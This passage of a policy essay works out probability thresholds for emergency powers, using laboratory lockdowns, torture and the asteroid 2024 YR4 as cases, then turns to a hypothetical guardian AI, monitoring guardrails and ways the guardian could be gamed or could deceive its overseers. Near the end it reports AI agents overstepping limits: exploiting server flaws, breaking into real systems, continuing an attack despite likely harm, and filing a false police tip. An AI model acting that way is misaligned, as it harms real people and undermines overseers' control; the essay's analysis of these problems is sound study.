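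The Supreme Court has left open the possibility of an exception for minor intrusions. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), it ruled that police could not search a young man at a bus stop merely because an anonymous caller had said he was carrying a gun. But it declined to say whether a report of a bomb would have to be as reliable. Because a pat-down is a small intrusion, a court could lower the standard for patting down a stranger who might have a bomb without lowering it for prison or torture.

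### The people who die if officials do not act

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reply that refusing to act also leads to innocent deaths. In the earlier example, with a one percent chance of a bomb that would kill 500,000 people and a one in four chance that torture would find it, a ban on torture leads to 1,250 more deaths on average. Those people also have rights, and they did not agree to die to protect the prisoner's rights.

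Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that death penalty opponents who think only of wrongly executed prisoners ignore the victims of murders that executions would prevent. They cited studies estimating that each execution prevented 18 murders. Waldron replied in the London Review of Books that legislators might prefer to be responsible for those murders rather than for executing innocent people, even if the murders would outnumber the wrongful executions. The estimate of 18 is also doubtful, because a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that such studies do not show whether the death penalty deters murder.

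The figure of 1,250 lives is also too high, because it compares torture with doing nothing. If ordinary questioning and searches would find the bomb one time in five, torture adds only five percentage points to the chance of finding it. That saves 250 more lives on average, fewer than the 1,000 deaths the torture is assumed to cause. But the reply would still work for a bomb that threatened ten times as many people, because torture would then save 2,500 more lives on average. Anyone who defends an absolute ban has to accept that it could someday lead to many deaths. The best reason to accept this is that officials acting on one percent suspicions would torture about 99 people with nothing to reveal for each one who knew something, and would seldom know whether the torture had helped.

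That reason is much weaker for mild measures. If the FBI had searched Zacarias Moussaoui's laptop in August 2001 and he had been innocent, the search would have wronged him slightly, and the government could largely have made up for it, whereas it could not have made up for the deaths the search might have prevented.

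## Setting a separate threshold for each emergency power

If each power has its own threshold, a law can let agents search a suspect's laptop on weak evidence and still require strong proof before they detain anyone. In the laboratory example, the incremental break-even is about 200,000 times higher for a regional lockdown than for an inspection, so a single threshold will be badly wrong for at least one of them. The alternative is to allow mild, reversible powers at a low probability and require a higher probability for each harsher power.

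Doctors have long used a short ladder of this kind. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor does nothing, between the two the doctor orders a test, and above the higher one the doctor treats without testing.

Suppose a drug helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a healthy one. With no test available, the doctor should prescribe it whenever the chance of disease is above 10 percent. If there is a harmless test that is right 95 percent of the time, the doctor should test anyone whose chance of disease is between about 0.6 and 68 percent, and prescribe without testing only above that range. A good test therefore lowers the probability at which the doctor should first act, and raises the probability needed to prescribe the drug without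 a test result.

### The thresholds for asteroids

Governments already have a series of thresholds for responding to asteroid threats, and two international groups run the system. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories that track asteroids and calculate their orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that might have to send a spacecraft to an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* contains three thresholds, which the agencies accepted in Vienna in February 2017.

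| Action | Probability of impact | Time until impact | Size of asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Any | Above 10 meters |
| Preparation on the ground begins | Above 10% | Within 20 years | Above 20 meters |
| Space agencies start planning missions | Above 1% | Within 50 years | Above 50 meters |

The agencies chose one percent for warnings as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and telling them too late, and because the public and governments can understand the number. They chose 10 meters because most objects larger than that could send a blast or fragments to the ground.

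Preparation on the ground starts later because planners first need to know roughly where the asteroid might come down, and they can't work that out until the probability of impact is around 10 percent. The minimum size for this step is low because the effects of the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 surprised experts. That asteroid was about 18 meters across, slightly below the minimum.

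Mission planning starts at one percent because a spacecraft may need decades of lead time to study the asteroid and then push it off course. The threshold for each response therefore depends on how long it takes to prepare as well as how much harm it does.

None of these reasons is a cost-benefit calculation. The figures are round numbers that experts thought sensible. In 2018 SMPAG kept them in its final version, which applies them only after astronomers have verified the data. They cover only warnings and plans, so the one-percent threshold leads to a notice and some planning, even though it is the same figure Cheney used. For missions to study, deflect or break up an asteroid, the United States developed separate benchmarks, which are part of the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021).

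### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The thresholds had their first real test in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had found asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December, and astronomers soon realized that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated its size at 40 to 90 meters. Such an asteroid could cause severe blast damage up to 80 kilometers from the point of impact, according to *Near Earth Asteroids*, an account by Kofler, an official at the UN's space office.

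On 27 January, three centers independently calculated that the chance of an impact had passed one percent. Two days later IAWN sent the UN a notice, the first it had ever issued, putting the chance at 1.3 percent. SMPAG met on 31 January and concluded that it was "too early to take immediate action". On 5 February, with the estimate at 1.6 percent, SMPAG still considered it premature to recommend a mission. The probability peaked at 3.1 percent, around 18 February according to the timeline in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025). No mission had been launched by 24 February, when the probability had fallen to 0.004 percent.

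The estimate rose to 3.1 percent because better observations had narrowed the asteroid's possible paths, not because the asteroid had become more dangerous. If astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth-widths long, with the Earth somewhere on it, and every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is one percent. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance triples. If later observations shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing. Two weeks before the peak, the analysts said at IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) that the figure would probably end up below 0.1 percent.

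A similar argument shows that accurate estimates limit how often officials reach the upper steps of any ladder. Suppose 1,000 threats each have a one percent chance of being real, so about ten are real. If later estimates are accurate, at least one in ten of the threats that reach 10 percent must be real, so no more than about 100 can reach it. An agency whose one-percent cases reach 10 percent much more often than one time in ten is making bad estimates, and an auditor can discover this without waiting for a catastrophe.

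The case also exposed a gap in the rules. They allow mission planning only for asteroids larger than 50 meters, but they do not specify which end of an estimated range counts, and the estimate for this asteroid ran from 40 to 90 meters. SMPAG treated the threshold as a reason to meet and consider the evidence, so it was free to wait. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured the asteroid at about 60 meters.

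The agencies have kept the thresholds. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) lists them as "completed and applied", and the 2018 version is still the final one. IAWN's *22nd Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2026) records a separate decision that a predicted impact on the Moon does not require a formal alert. The question arose because asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that new Webb observations have ruled out that impact.

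### Why asteroids are the easy case

Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit without making it change course or arrive sooner, and anyone with a good enough telescope can check their work. A rival who wanted to fake a threat would have to fool observatories in many countries. The date of a possible impact is usually the first thing astronomers know for certain, so agencies can tell how long they have to gather evidence.

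A laboratory making a pathogen differs in all these ways. Its staff may keep the dangerous work out of the records, and a competitor may send in a false report. If the staff learn that a first test was positive, they may move the pathogen or release it. They may also study the thresholds and stay below them, for example by dividing the work among three sites that each look only slightly suspicious. Nobody knows the date by which officials must decide. Every inspection also burdens people who are probably innocent, whereas observing an asteroid harms nobody.

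A ladder for human threats should therefore include some random inspections, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding inspection by staying just below a threshold. In the laboratory example, random inspections are justified because even an untested laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, which is five times the probability at which an inspection breaks even.

### A ladder for the laboratory example

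The screening program covered 100,000 laboratories, one of them dangerous, with a test that is right 99 percent of the time. The table assigns a step to each power and compares that step with the incremental break-even. The last column gives the most harm, measured in deaths, that a response could do at that step and still be better than the next milder response.

| Power | Evidence required | Probability | Incremental break-even | Assumed harm | Most harm allowed |
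|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | One positive test | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 1 | About 500 |
| Seizure | Two positive tests and outside confirmation | 9% | 0.025% | 100 | About 36,000 |
| Regional lockdown | Three positive tests | 91% | 39.8% | 20,000 | About 45,000 |

The probability is above the break-even for each step. For the first two, it is so far above that they would be justified even if the assumed harm were badly wrong. The margin for lockdown is much smaller, and if a lockdown did as much harm as 50,000 deaths, three positive tests would not justify it.

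The ladder is stricter than the break-even figures alone require. A government could justify inspecting all 100,000 laboratories, which would save 500,000 lives on average and do as much harm as 100,000 deaths. But inspecting only the 1,000 or so that test positive would save 495,000 lives on average and do about a hundredth of the harm. Waiting for a second positive test before seizing a laboratory would spare about 990 harmless ones.

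For lockdown, the third test is essential. At 9 percent, locking down a region instead of only seizing the laboratory saves about 4,500 more lives on average but does additional harm equivalent to 19,900 deaths.

Over the whole program, the government would inspect about 1,000 laboratories, seize about eleven and lock down one region. If testing takes no time and does no harm, the expected total is about 88,000 deaths or their equivalent, compared with a million if the government does nothing. The total would be about 289,000 if the government followed Cheney's rule literally, doing nothing after one positive test and locking down a region after two, because the probability would then be above one percent.

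The probabilities and break-evens in the table are calculated from judgements about how much harm a lockdown does, how much of the loss each response prevents and how many laboratories are dangerous. If only one in a million laboratories were dangerous, three positive tests would mean a 49 percent chance of danger, which barely justifies a lockdown. If only one in ten million were, the chance would be 9 percent, too low to justify one. The law should therefore state its thresholds as probabilities and make the agency recalculate how many positive tests it needs whenever its estimates change.

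Requiring outside confirmation before a seizure is also a judgement call. It guards against shared errors, such as the one caused by the vaccine strain, which could otherwise lead to about 500 needless seizures and as much harm as 50,000 deaths.

The legislature also has to decide whether it can accept seizing ten innocent laboratories for each dangerous one. The 9 percent threshold for seizure is far below the roughly 45 percent that American judges associate with probable cause, so seizure would need a special law, ideally one that compensates the innocent. Inspection is closer to existing practice, because health inspectors routinely visit restaurants without suspecting anyone. The 91 percent threshold for lockdown is close to the judges' figure for a criminal conviction.

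### Limits that a threshold does not supply

A threshold determines only when a power becomes available, not whether officials need it, how widely they may use it or when they have to stop.

Many laws allow only the least harmful effective means, a test that is hard to apply when no option is certain to work. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) gives the example of a man who can stop an attacker by disarming her, which would break her rib and has a 50 percent chance of working, or by shooting her dead, which has a 90 percent chance. If he must use the mildest method that might work, he would have to try disarming her even if that had only a 10 percent chance of success, but if he may use whatever works best, he could kill her even if shooting were only five percentage points more likely to work.

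The paper's solution is to compare the options in pairs and ask whether the extra protection justifies the extra harm. This is the reasoning behind the incremental break-even, except that the paper gives more weight to harm to bystanders than to harm to the attacker.

Officials should have to make this comparison in each case, even when the probability is above the threshold. Suppose inspectors find the pathogen in a sealed freezer and confirm that none of it has left the building. The threat is now certain, far above the threshold for a lockdown, but removing the freezer would end it, and a lockdown would add nothing.

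The legislature can base the cap on scale on the program's own figures. If the tests work as well as the agency claims, it will seize about eleven laboratories, with about a 1 in 300 chance of needing to seize more than twenty. A law could stop the agency at twenty until the legislature agrees to more. An agency that reaches this limit probably has worse tests than it thought, or is misusing its power. But the agency would also reach it if a real plot involved thirty laboratories, so the legislature has to be able to raise the limit within a day.

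Expiry matters because a power's harms and the evidence about the threat both change. Suppose the harm of 20,000 deaths comes from one month of lockdown, and a second month would do the same harm but prevent only 25,000 further deaths if the threat is real. The second month is worthwhile only if the probability that the threat is real is above 80 percent, twice the threshold for the first month.

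Meanwhile, investigators will have been searching for the pathogen. Suppose each search has a 90 percent chance of finding it if it is there. After one search finds nothing, the probability that it is there falls from 91 to 49 percent. After a second, independent search finds nothing, the probability falls to 9 percent, so the lockdown should end. Officials who renew the order because of the three original tests are counting old evidence again and ignoring the failed searches. Each renewal should depend on a new estimate that includes those searches.

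Officials could reply that the staff have hidden the pathogen well. If a search would find it only three times in ten, one failed search leaves the probability at 87 percent. The staff may have hidden it well, but officials can say so after every failed search. Before each search, they should have to record how likely it is to succeed.

IAWN made a rule of this kind for 2024 YR4. At its early February 2025 meeting, it decided to send another notice if the impact probability rose above 10 percent or fell below 1 percent. If neither happened, it would report again when the asteroid faded from view around April. A notice is a much milder measure than a lockdown, but governments knew what would end the alert and when they would next hear about it.

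### Doyle's four standards

A ladder with numbers works best when officials can test for a threat repeatedly. They usually cannot do so when deciding whether to use force against a country or group that has not yet attacked. The political scientist Michael Doyle proposed a scheme without numbers for that decision. In his 2008 book *Striking First*, he argues that the traditional legal test is too strict and the Bush administration's test is too loose.

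The traditional test for a preemptive strike goes back to 1837, when Canadian militiamen under British command burned the American steamer *Caroline*. It requires an overwhelming need to strike and no time to deliberate. Doyle found only one case that came close to meeting it, a Dutch action against Japan in December 1941. He also rejected the one-percent doctrine. He feared that if all states followed it, each would attack to forestall the others' preventive strikes, Wachter reports in *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*.

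Doyle's own standards are these:

- Lethality: how many people would probably die if nobody removed the threat.
- Likelihood: how probable the attack is, judging by the other side's conduct as well as its weapons.
- Legitimacy: whether the response is proportionate and necessary, and whether leaders have deliberated properly.
- Legality: whether the other side is breaking the law, and how closely the response keeps to it.

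The first two are severity and probability thresholds without figures, and legitimacy covers much the same ground as the least harmful means. The ladder has no equivalent of legality. Doyle separates mild measures from harsh ones. In Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), a debate about the book, he defends the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 but says an invasion would have been unjustified. He opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq because sanctions were already working, which means he compared the war with the next milder response, as the incremental break-even requires.

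Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, replied that a clever lawyer could make almost any case fit the four standards. In 2000 he had spent three days in meetings with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il. Kim had dangerous weapons and made many threats, so Koh could have written a memo that justified bombing him on all four grounds, though an attack would have been a mistake. Koh also feared that countries would strike early because they expected others to. He preferred a flat ban, and a leader who broke it would have to plead necessity afterwards, like a driver who runs a red light to save a bus full of children. Doyle answered that he wanted leaders to make their case before acting, while others could still challenge it.

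Numerical thresholds would partly answer Koh. A lawyer can stretch the word "likely" to cover a 9 percent chance but would find it harder to claim 40 percent when the tests show 9. But a number helps only if somebody can check it, and nobody can run three independent tests on a foreign leader's intentions. For wars, Doyle's public argument is probably more useful than any percentage. Koh's ban suits powers that a legislature never wants to authorize, such as torture, which should stay banned however likely the catastrophe is.

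Another critic, Preble, identified a consideration that Doyle left out. In *Striking First*, a review of the book, Preble complained that the debate assumed preventive wars achieve their aims at a reasonable cost. A ladder based on break-even probabilities avoids this mistake because its formula includes both cost and effectiveness.

McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, argued that force may be aimed only at people who bear some responsibility for the threat. He imagines soldiers training at their bases, unaware that their leaders are planning a war. Lockdown raises the same problem for the ladder, because it confines a whole region of people who have done nothing, while a seizure mostly affects the people under suspicion. The legislature could give extra weight to the harm done to people in the region. If that harm counted double, the threshold for lockdown would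 rise to about 80 percent, which three positive tests still meet. If it counted triple, no probability would be high enough to justify a lockdown.

### Threats that unfold in hours

By the time officials have three positive tests, the pathogen may be on an airplane. Even the asteroid ladder may have been too slow. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* reports that planetary defense experts considered eight years too short to prepare a mission to deflect the asteroid. But IAWN's *21st Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) reports that starting in 2026 would have been "extremely challenging" but not necessarily too late.

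Part of the objection is mistaken, because officials can skip steps when the evidence changes suddenly. If a staff member walks out with a video of the pathogen and the plans for releasing it, the probability may jump from almost nothing to 95 percent, and the government can order a lockdown at once. Doyle also allows for this. A president who learns that hijackers are flying a radioactive bomb towards a city may shoot the plane down without consulting anyone, but has time to go to Congress and the Security Council if a group is still trying to buy such a bomb.

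The decision is harder when the evidence is weak and there is no time to gather more. Suppose two tests are positive, the probability is 9 percent and the third result will come too late. Urgency does not make the threat more likely, so seizure is still better than lockdown. In one of every eleven such cases, the threat will be real and about 50,000 people will die whom a lockdown would have saved. But saving them would require locking down all eleven regions, which would cause additional harm equal to about 219,000 deaths.

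Urgency does lower the threshold for a stronger power when it makes the milder one less effective. If the pathogen may already have left the building, a seizure might prevent only 50 percent of the deaths instead of 90. The threshold for lockdown then falls from 39.8 to 4.4 percent, and two positive tests are enough to meet it. Officials who want to skip a step should therefore have to explain why the milder power would fail, not just that time is short.

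A government can also add short, reversible steps for fast threats. Suppose closing a laboratory for one day, while a second test runs, does as much harm as five deaths and prevents 60 percent of the loss, compared with 50 percent for an inspection alone. The closure is better than the inspection at any probability above 1 in 25,000, and a single positive test raises the probability to about 25 times that threshold. If the second test is negative, the laboratory reopens the next morning.

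The rest depends on preparation. In a draft plan for asteroids discovered late, SMPAG warns that there will be little time to build anything, so agencies will have to rely on existing spacecraft and rockets. In the Outer Space Institute's decision tree for planetary defense, the ideal response begins with an international agreement made before anyone detects a threat. Governments can also settle in advance who may act without asking for approval. When an asteroid is only hours away, NASA can alert other federal agencies without waiting for the White House, as the National Science and Technology Council confirmed in 2021. That permission covers only a warning, which does little harm if it turns out to be wrong.

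## Giving the trigger to a guardian AI

Like NASA, a guardian AI would need the freedom to act without asking first, but its measures would be much stronger than a warning. It could use them in thousands of places at once, before anyone had looked at the evidence. Nobody has built such a system, but several writers have described one.

### From a nanny to surveillance on standby

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would protect humanity from its own technology for up to 200 years and then hand control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing and that its advance lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He also thought a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a vastly more intelligent machine that was sure to be friendly. The nanny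 would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its designers would strongly inhibit it from changing its own goals or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

The nanny's mandate is much wider than a minimal set of common rules. It includes abolishing disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and preventing any technology that would threaten the nanny's ability to pursue its other goals. The last clause works as a trigger, but it has no threshold for probability or severity, so a small chance of a small interference would be enough for the nanny to act. The inhibition against unpopular acts gives minorities little protection, because if the nanny locked down a region of ten million people, the other eight billion might approve.

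Goertzel answered the objection that the nanny would become a dictator by arguing that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine built around fixed goals has no such reason to change them. Even if he is right, the designers could describe the goals badly, which he called a tough problem without a perfect solution. He proposed making the nanny open to suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals, but admitted that it could misunderstand that instruction too.

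*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers whether an institution could use AI to enforce a fixed constitution for a very long time. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. One example it gives of a goal the institution could preserve is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to the guardian's narrow mandate. The institution would store the constitution's text in many places and use error correction to keep it intact. For a new kind of case, it could ask for a ruling from a fresh copy of the original AI, whose values would have had no chance to drift. It could also brief many copies in slightly different ways and take a majority vote. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions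 of years.

The three researchers argue only that this is feasible, and they warn that an institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk. A badly chosen trigger would last just as long. Suppose the constitution requires a lockdown after three positive tests. If dangerous laboratories later become a hundred times rarer, three positive tests will be too little evidence, and the guardian will keep ordering needless lockdowns for centuries. A vote among copies corrects random errors but not this one, because every copy follows the same rule. People must therefore be able to amend the constitution, even if that makes it less stable.

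In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom described a system in which AI monitors people and humans make most of the decisions. He hypothesized that at some level of technology, civilization becomes extremely likely to be devastated unless states greatly strengthen policing and global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon" everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he called a "freedom tag" to make it sound Orwellian. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing and send suspicious scenes to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch an inspector, the police or a drone. At $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than one percent of the world's economic output.

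A state could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admitted that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone may later switch the rest on. He suggested requiring permission from several independent parties before the system operates. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also takes the hypothesis seriously but wants an answer that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance" as one possibility.

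### Detention at one percent

Cheney's one percent also appears in Bostrom's paper, which imagines a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom writes that without universal monitoring, frightened states might try extreme measures, such as locking people up whenever "unreliable indicators" suggest a greater than one percent chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

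This is a prediction about public opinion, and Bostrom does not recommend the policy. He writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance. He also mentions milder versions, such as barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment or making only people on a watchlist wear the tags.

Achieving a ratio of a hundred innocent people to one plotter requires better evidence than the word "unreliable" suggests. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. A single test that is right 99 percent of the time would flag nearly all of them, along with 80 million innocent people, or about 10,000 for each plotter. A second, independent test of the same quality would reduce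 the number of innocent people flagged to about 800,000, or roughly a hundred for each plotter. If the two tests shared a source of error, that number could stay in the tens of millions.

With stakes this high, the break-even calculation supports detention. Suppose each plotter would kill 500,000 people and prison would always prevent it. Detaining someone with a one percent chance of being a plotter then saves 5,000 lives on average. Even if barring suspects from equipment would prevent 95 percent of the attacks, detention would save 250 more lives per suspect than the ban, and few people think one wrongful imprisonment is as bad as 250 deaths. As with torture, rejecting detention requires either a fixed standard of proof or a good reason to distrust the one percent estimate. In Bostrom's story, the ruined cities are evidence that the danger is real, but a guardian acting before any attack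 would have only its own estimate.

Robin Hanson, the economist who suggested a reply to Pascal's mugging, responded to the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He worried that unlikely, extreme cases are a bad basis for policy, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. One can usually match an extreme story for more government power with an equally extreme story against it, and the two are very hard to weigh. He was also skeptical that small groups were becoming more destructive, since he had seen no data series showing this. That is a fair reply to a claim about the past, but the guardian's supporters mostly worry about inventions that do not exist yet.

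### How a machine could apply a threshold

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out a way for a machine to apply a probability threshold when it is unsure how the world works. The machine considers many theories and uses its observations to update the probability of each one. Before it acts, a separate check, which they call a guardrail, does the following:

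- It keeps every theory that is still plausible and discards the rest.
- It asks how likely the act is to cause harm according to each remaining theory.
- It takes the highest of these probabilities and blocks the act if that number is above a fixed limit, C.

Suppose an AI system that runs a laboratory's equipment is about to ship a sample and has three theories about what the sample contains.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that shipping causes an outbreak |
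|---|---|---|
| Vaccine strain | 90% | 0.01% |
| Weakened pathogen | 9% | 2% |
| Pandemic pathogen | 1% | 60% |

Weighted by the probability of each theory, the chance of an outbreak is about 0.8 percent. If C is one percent, a machine that uses this average will ship the sample. The guardrail may not allow it, depending on which theories count as plausible, and that depends on a number called alpha (α). The machine ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps theory n if

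P(theory n) ≥ α × [P(theory 1) + … + P(theory n)]

With α at 0.2, only the vaccine theory stays on the list, the highest chance of harm is 0.01 percent and the machine ships the sample. With α at 0.05, the weakened-pathogen theory also stays, the highest chance of harm is 2 percent and the guardrail blocks the shipment. With α at 0.01, the pandemic-pathogen theory stays too and the highest chance of harm rises to 60 percent. The machine is then applying the one-percent doctrine to its own acts, because it treats a theory with a one percent probability as if it were certain.

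A low α comes with a guarantee. Let δ (delta) be the risk of failure that the designers will accept. If α is smaller than δ times the probability that the machine initially assigned to the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the guardrail will never underestimate the true chance of harm, however long the machine runs. For example, if the machine initially assigned the true theory a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the designers want to be 95 percent sure, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. The guarantee fails if the initial probability was zero. Designers also do not know which theory is true, so they can only guess how low α needs to be.

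Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated ten-armed bandit, a game that resembles a row of ten slot machines. Each arm has a known set of features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The player starts out considering 1,024 possible lists equally likely and learns from each payout. But if a payout exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games.

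With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the player often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every move, so the player rarely died but earned little reward. It blocked this much even when C was fairly high, because with so many theories still on the list, at least one usually predicted an explosion. A 95 percent guarantee in this game would require an α of about 1 in 20,000, close to the end of the scale where the guardrail blocks almost every move. At middling values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

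Choosing C is similarly difficult. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list let many players die when C was 10 percent, because a player who takes a 10 percent risk of death on each of 25 turns has a 93 percent chance of dying. A guardian would act far more than 25 times, so its designers have to limit the total risk it takes in a year as well as the risk of each act.

### When caution means intervening

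The guardrail is cautious because it blocks the machine's own acts. Suppose a guardian instead uses the same calculation to decide whether to stop a laboratory from shipping the sample in the table. It allows the shipment with α at 0.2 and stops it with α at 0.01. Lowering α therefore makes the guardian intervene more, whereas it makes a machine that restrains only itself act less. A player in the bandit game who may not move loses only some reward, but a guardian with the same settings would stop nearly everyone from doing anything that one of its theories linked to a disaster.

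The remedy is to apply the guardrail to the guardian's own interventions as well. The designers have to define harm so that it includes the harm interventions do. Suppose they count as harm anything at least as bad as 1,000 deaths and set C at one percent. In the laboratory example, an inspection passes. So does a raid with a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing the pathogen, if the chance is no higher under any plausible theory. A regional lockdown is certain to do as much harm as 20,000 deaths, so the guardian may never order one, however likely the threat. This limit holds even if the guardian's estimate of the threat is wildly wrong.

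Under such a limit, only people could order a lockdown, even when the probability is above 39.8 percent and a lockdown is the best response. In other cases, the probability of harm will exceed C whether the guardian stops a shipment or lets it go. The guardrail then leaves the guardian doing nothing, although one danger may be ten times as likely as the other. The guardian can report both probabilities, but the guardrail has no rule for choosing between them.

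Anthropic has so far chosen caution that leads to inaction. Its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, absolutely prohibits a few things, including helping anyone make biological weapons. These prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions and do not direct it to prevent other people's attacks, so Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing. Under the constitution, if Claude disagrees with its instructions, it should raise concerns, ask for authorization or decline, and keep a strong preference for conventional behavior over drastic action of its own. A guardian's designers would have to relax that preference, at least for some powers.

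### People who know the trigger

Some of the people a guardian watches will study its trigger. A business rival can set it off with forged evidence, and a plotter can hide by causing false alarms elsewhere. In the screening program, a laboratory with one positive test has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. If someone forges positive results for 9,000 more harmless laboratories, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000, which is too low to justify a seizure but high enough to justify an inspection. If the guardian has enough inspectors for 1,000 visits a month, it will now need ten months to visit every flagged laboratory, and the dangerous one could be the last.

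Forged evidence can also stop the guardian from acting. Its raids have to pass the harm test, so a plotter might leave hints that forcing the door will release the pathogen. If the guardian considers even theories with a one percent probability, an unconvincing bluff could stop a raid. The lower the designers set α, the easier it is to deter or provoke the guardian with forged evidence.

Plotters could stay below the threshold by dividing their work between two sites. To catch them, the guardian could look for pairs of laboratories that have each failed one test, but the 1,000 harmless laboratories that fail the first test by chance form 499,500 pairs. The guardian needs evidence that connects two particular sites, such as shared staff or a shipment between them. A group that obtained a copy of the guardian's software could also rewrite its purchase orders until the copy gave them a low score.

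Secrecy would help against such tricks, but people cannot obey or challenge a rule they are not allowed to read. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) includes public, general rules among the conditions for giving an AI authority. A reasonable compromise is to publish the thresholds and the powers but keep the test details and the dates of random inspections secret.

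The guardian could also deceive its overseers. Bengio and colleagues list an open problem: how to ensure that an AI has not learned to exploit loopholes in the program that estimates its risks. They also discuss tampering with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that a machine should avoid harm fits the data as well as the theory that it should avoid recorded harm, so the machine cannot learn from experience which one its designers meant. A low α helps because it keeps both theories under consideration. If tampering itself counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

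### What AI agents have done outside their instructions

No AI has yet had a guardian's powers, but AI agents already act on real websites and computer systems, sometimes in ways nobody intended. In July 2026 Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip.

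The case is useful mainly as a warning about delay. A spam filter stopped the tip before any detective wasted time on it, but the people responsible for the model took nearly three months to tell the police. A guardian that wrongly closed a laboratory could do a great deal of damage in that time. The case is not evidence of how often a guardian would raise false alarms, because the model had not misjudged a threat.

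Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server and reached data that should have required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects. It called most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This habit would be dangerous in a guardian, because the limits on its powers will sometimes prevent it from completing its task. A guardian that is allowed to inspect but not seize might shut a laboratory down some other way, such as by cutting off its electricity.

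More serious incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, for which the testers had removed the usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In four earlier incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic later altered one of those transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but continued the attack.

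Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also notes that the models stayed focused on their exercises and in some cases tried to stop. But a guardian's work would not be ordinary use, because the guardian might have to break into a plotter's computers and would constantly have to tell real threats from drills.

The search for these incidents is an example of large-scale screening by AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents and no others as severe, or one for every 2.3 million flagged. The false alarms did no harm because a flag only led to Claude reading the transcript. If each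 flag had led to suspending a user's account, the same screening would have caused millions of needless suspensions.

### Acting alone, acting provisionally or only warning

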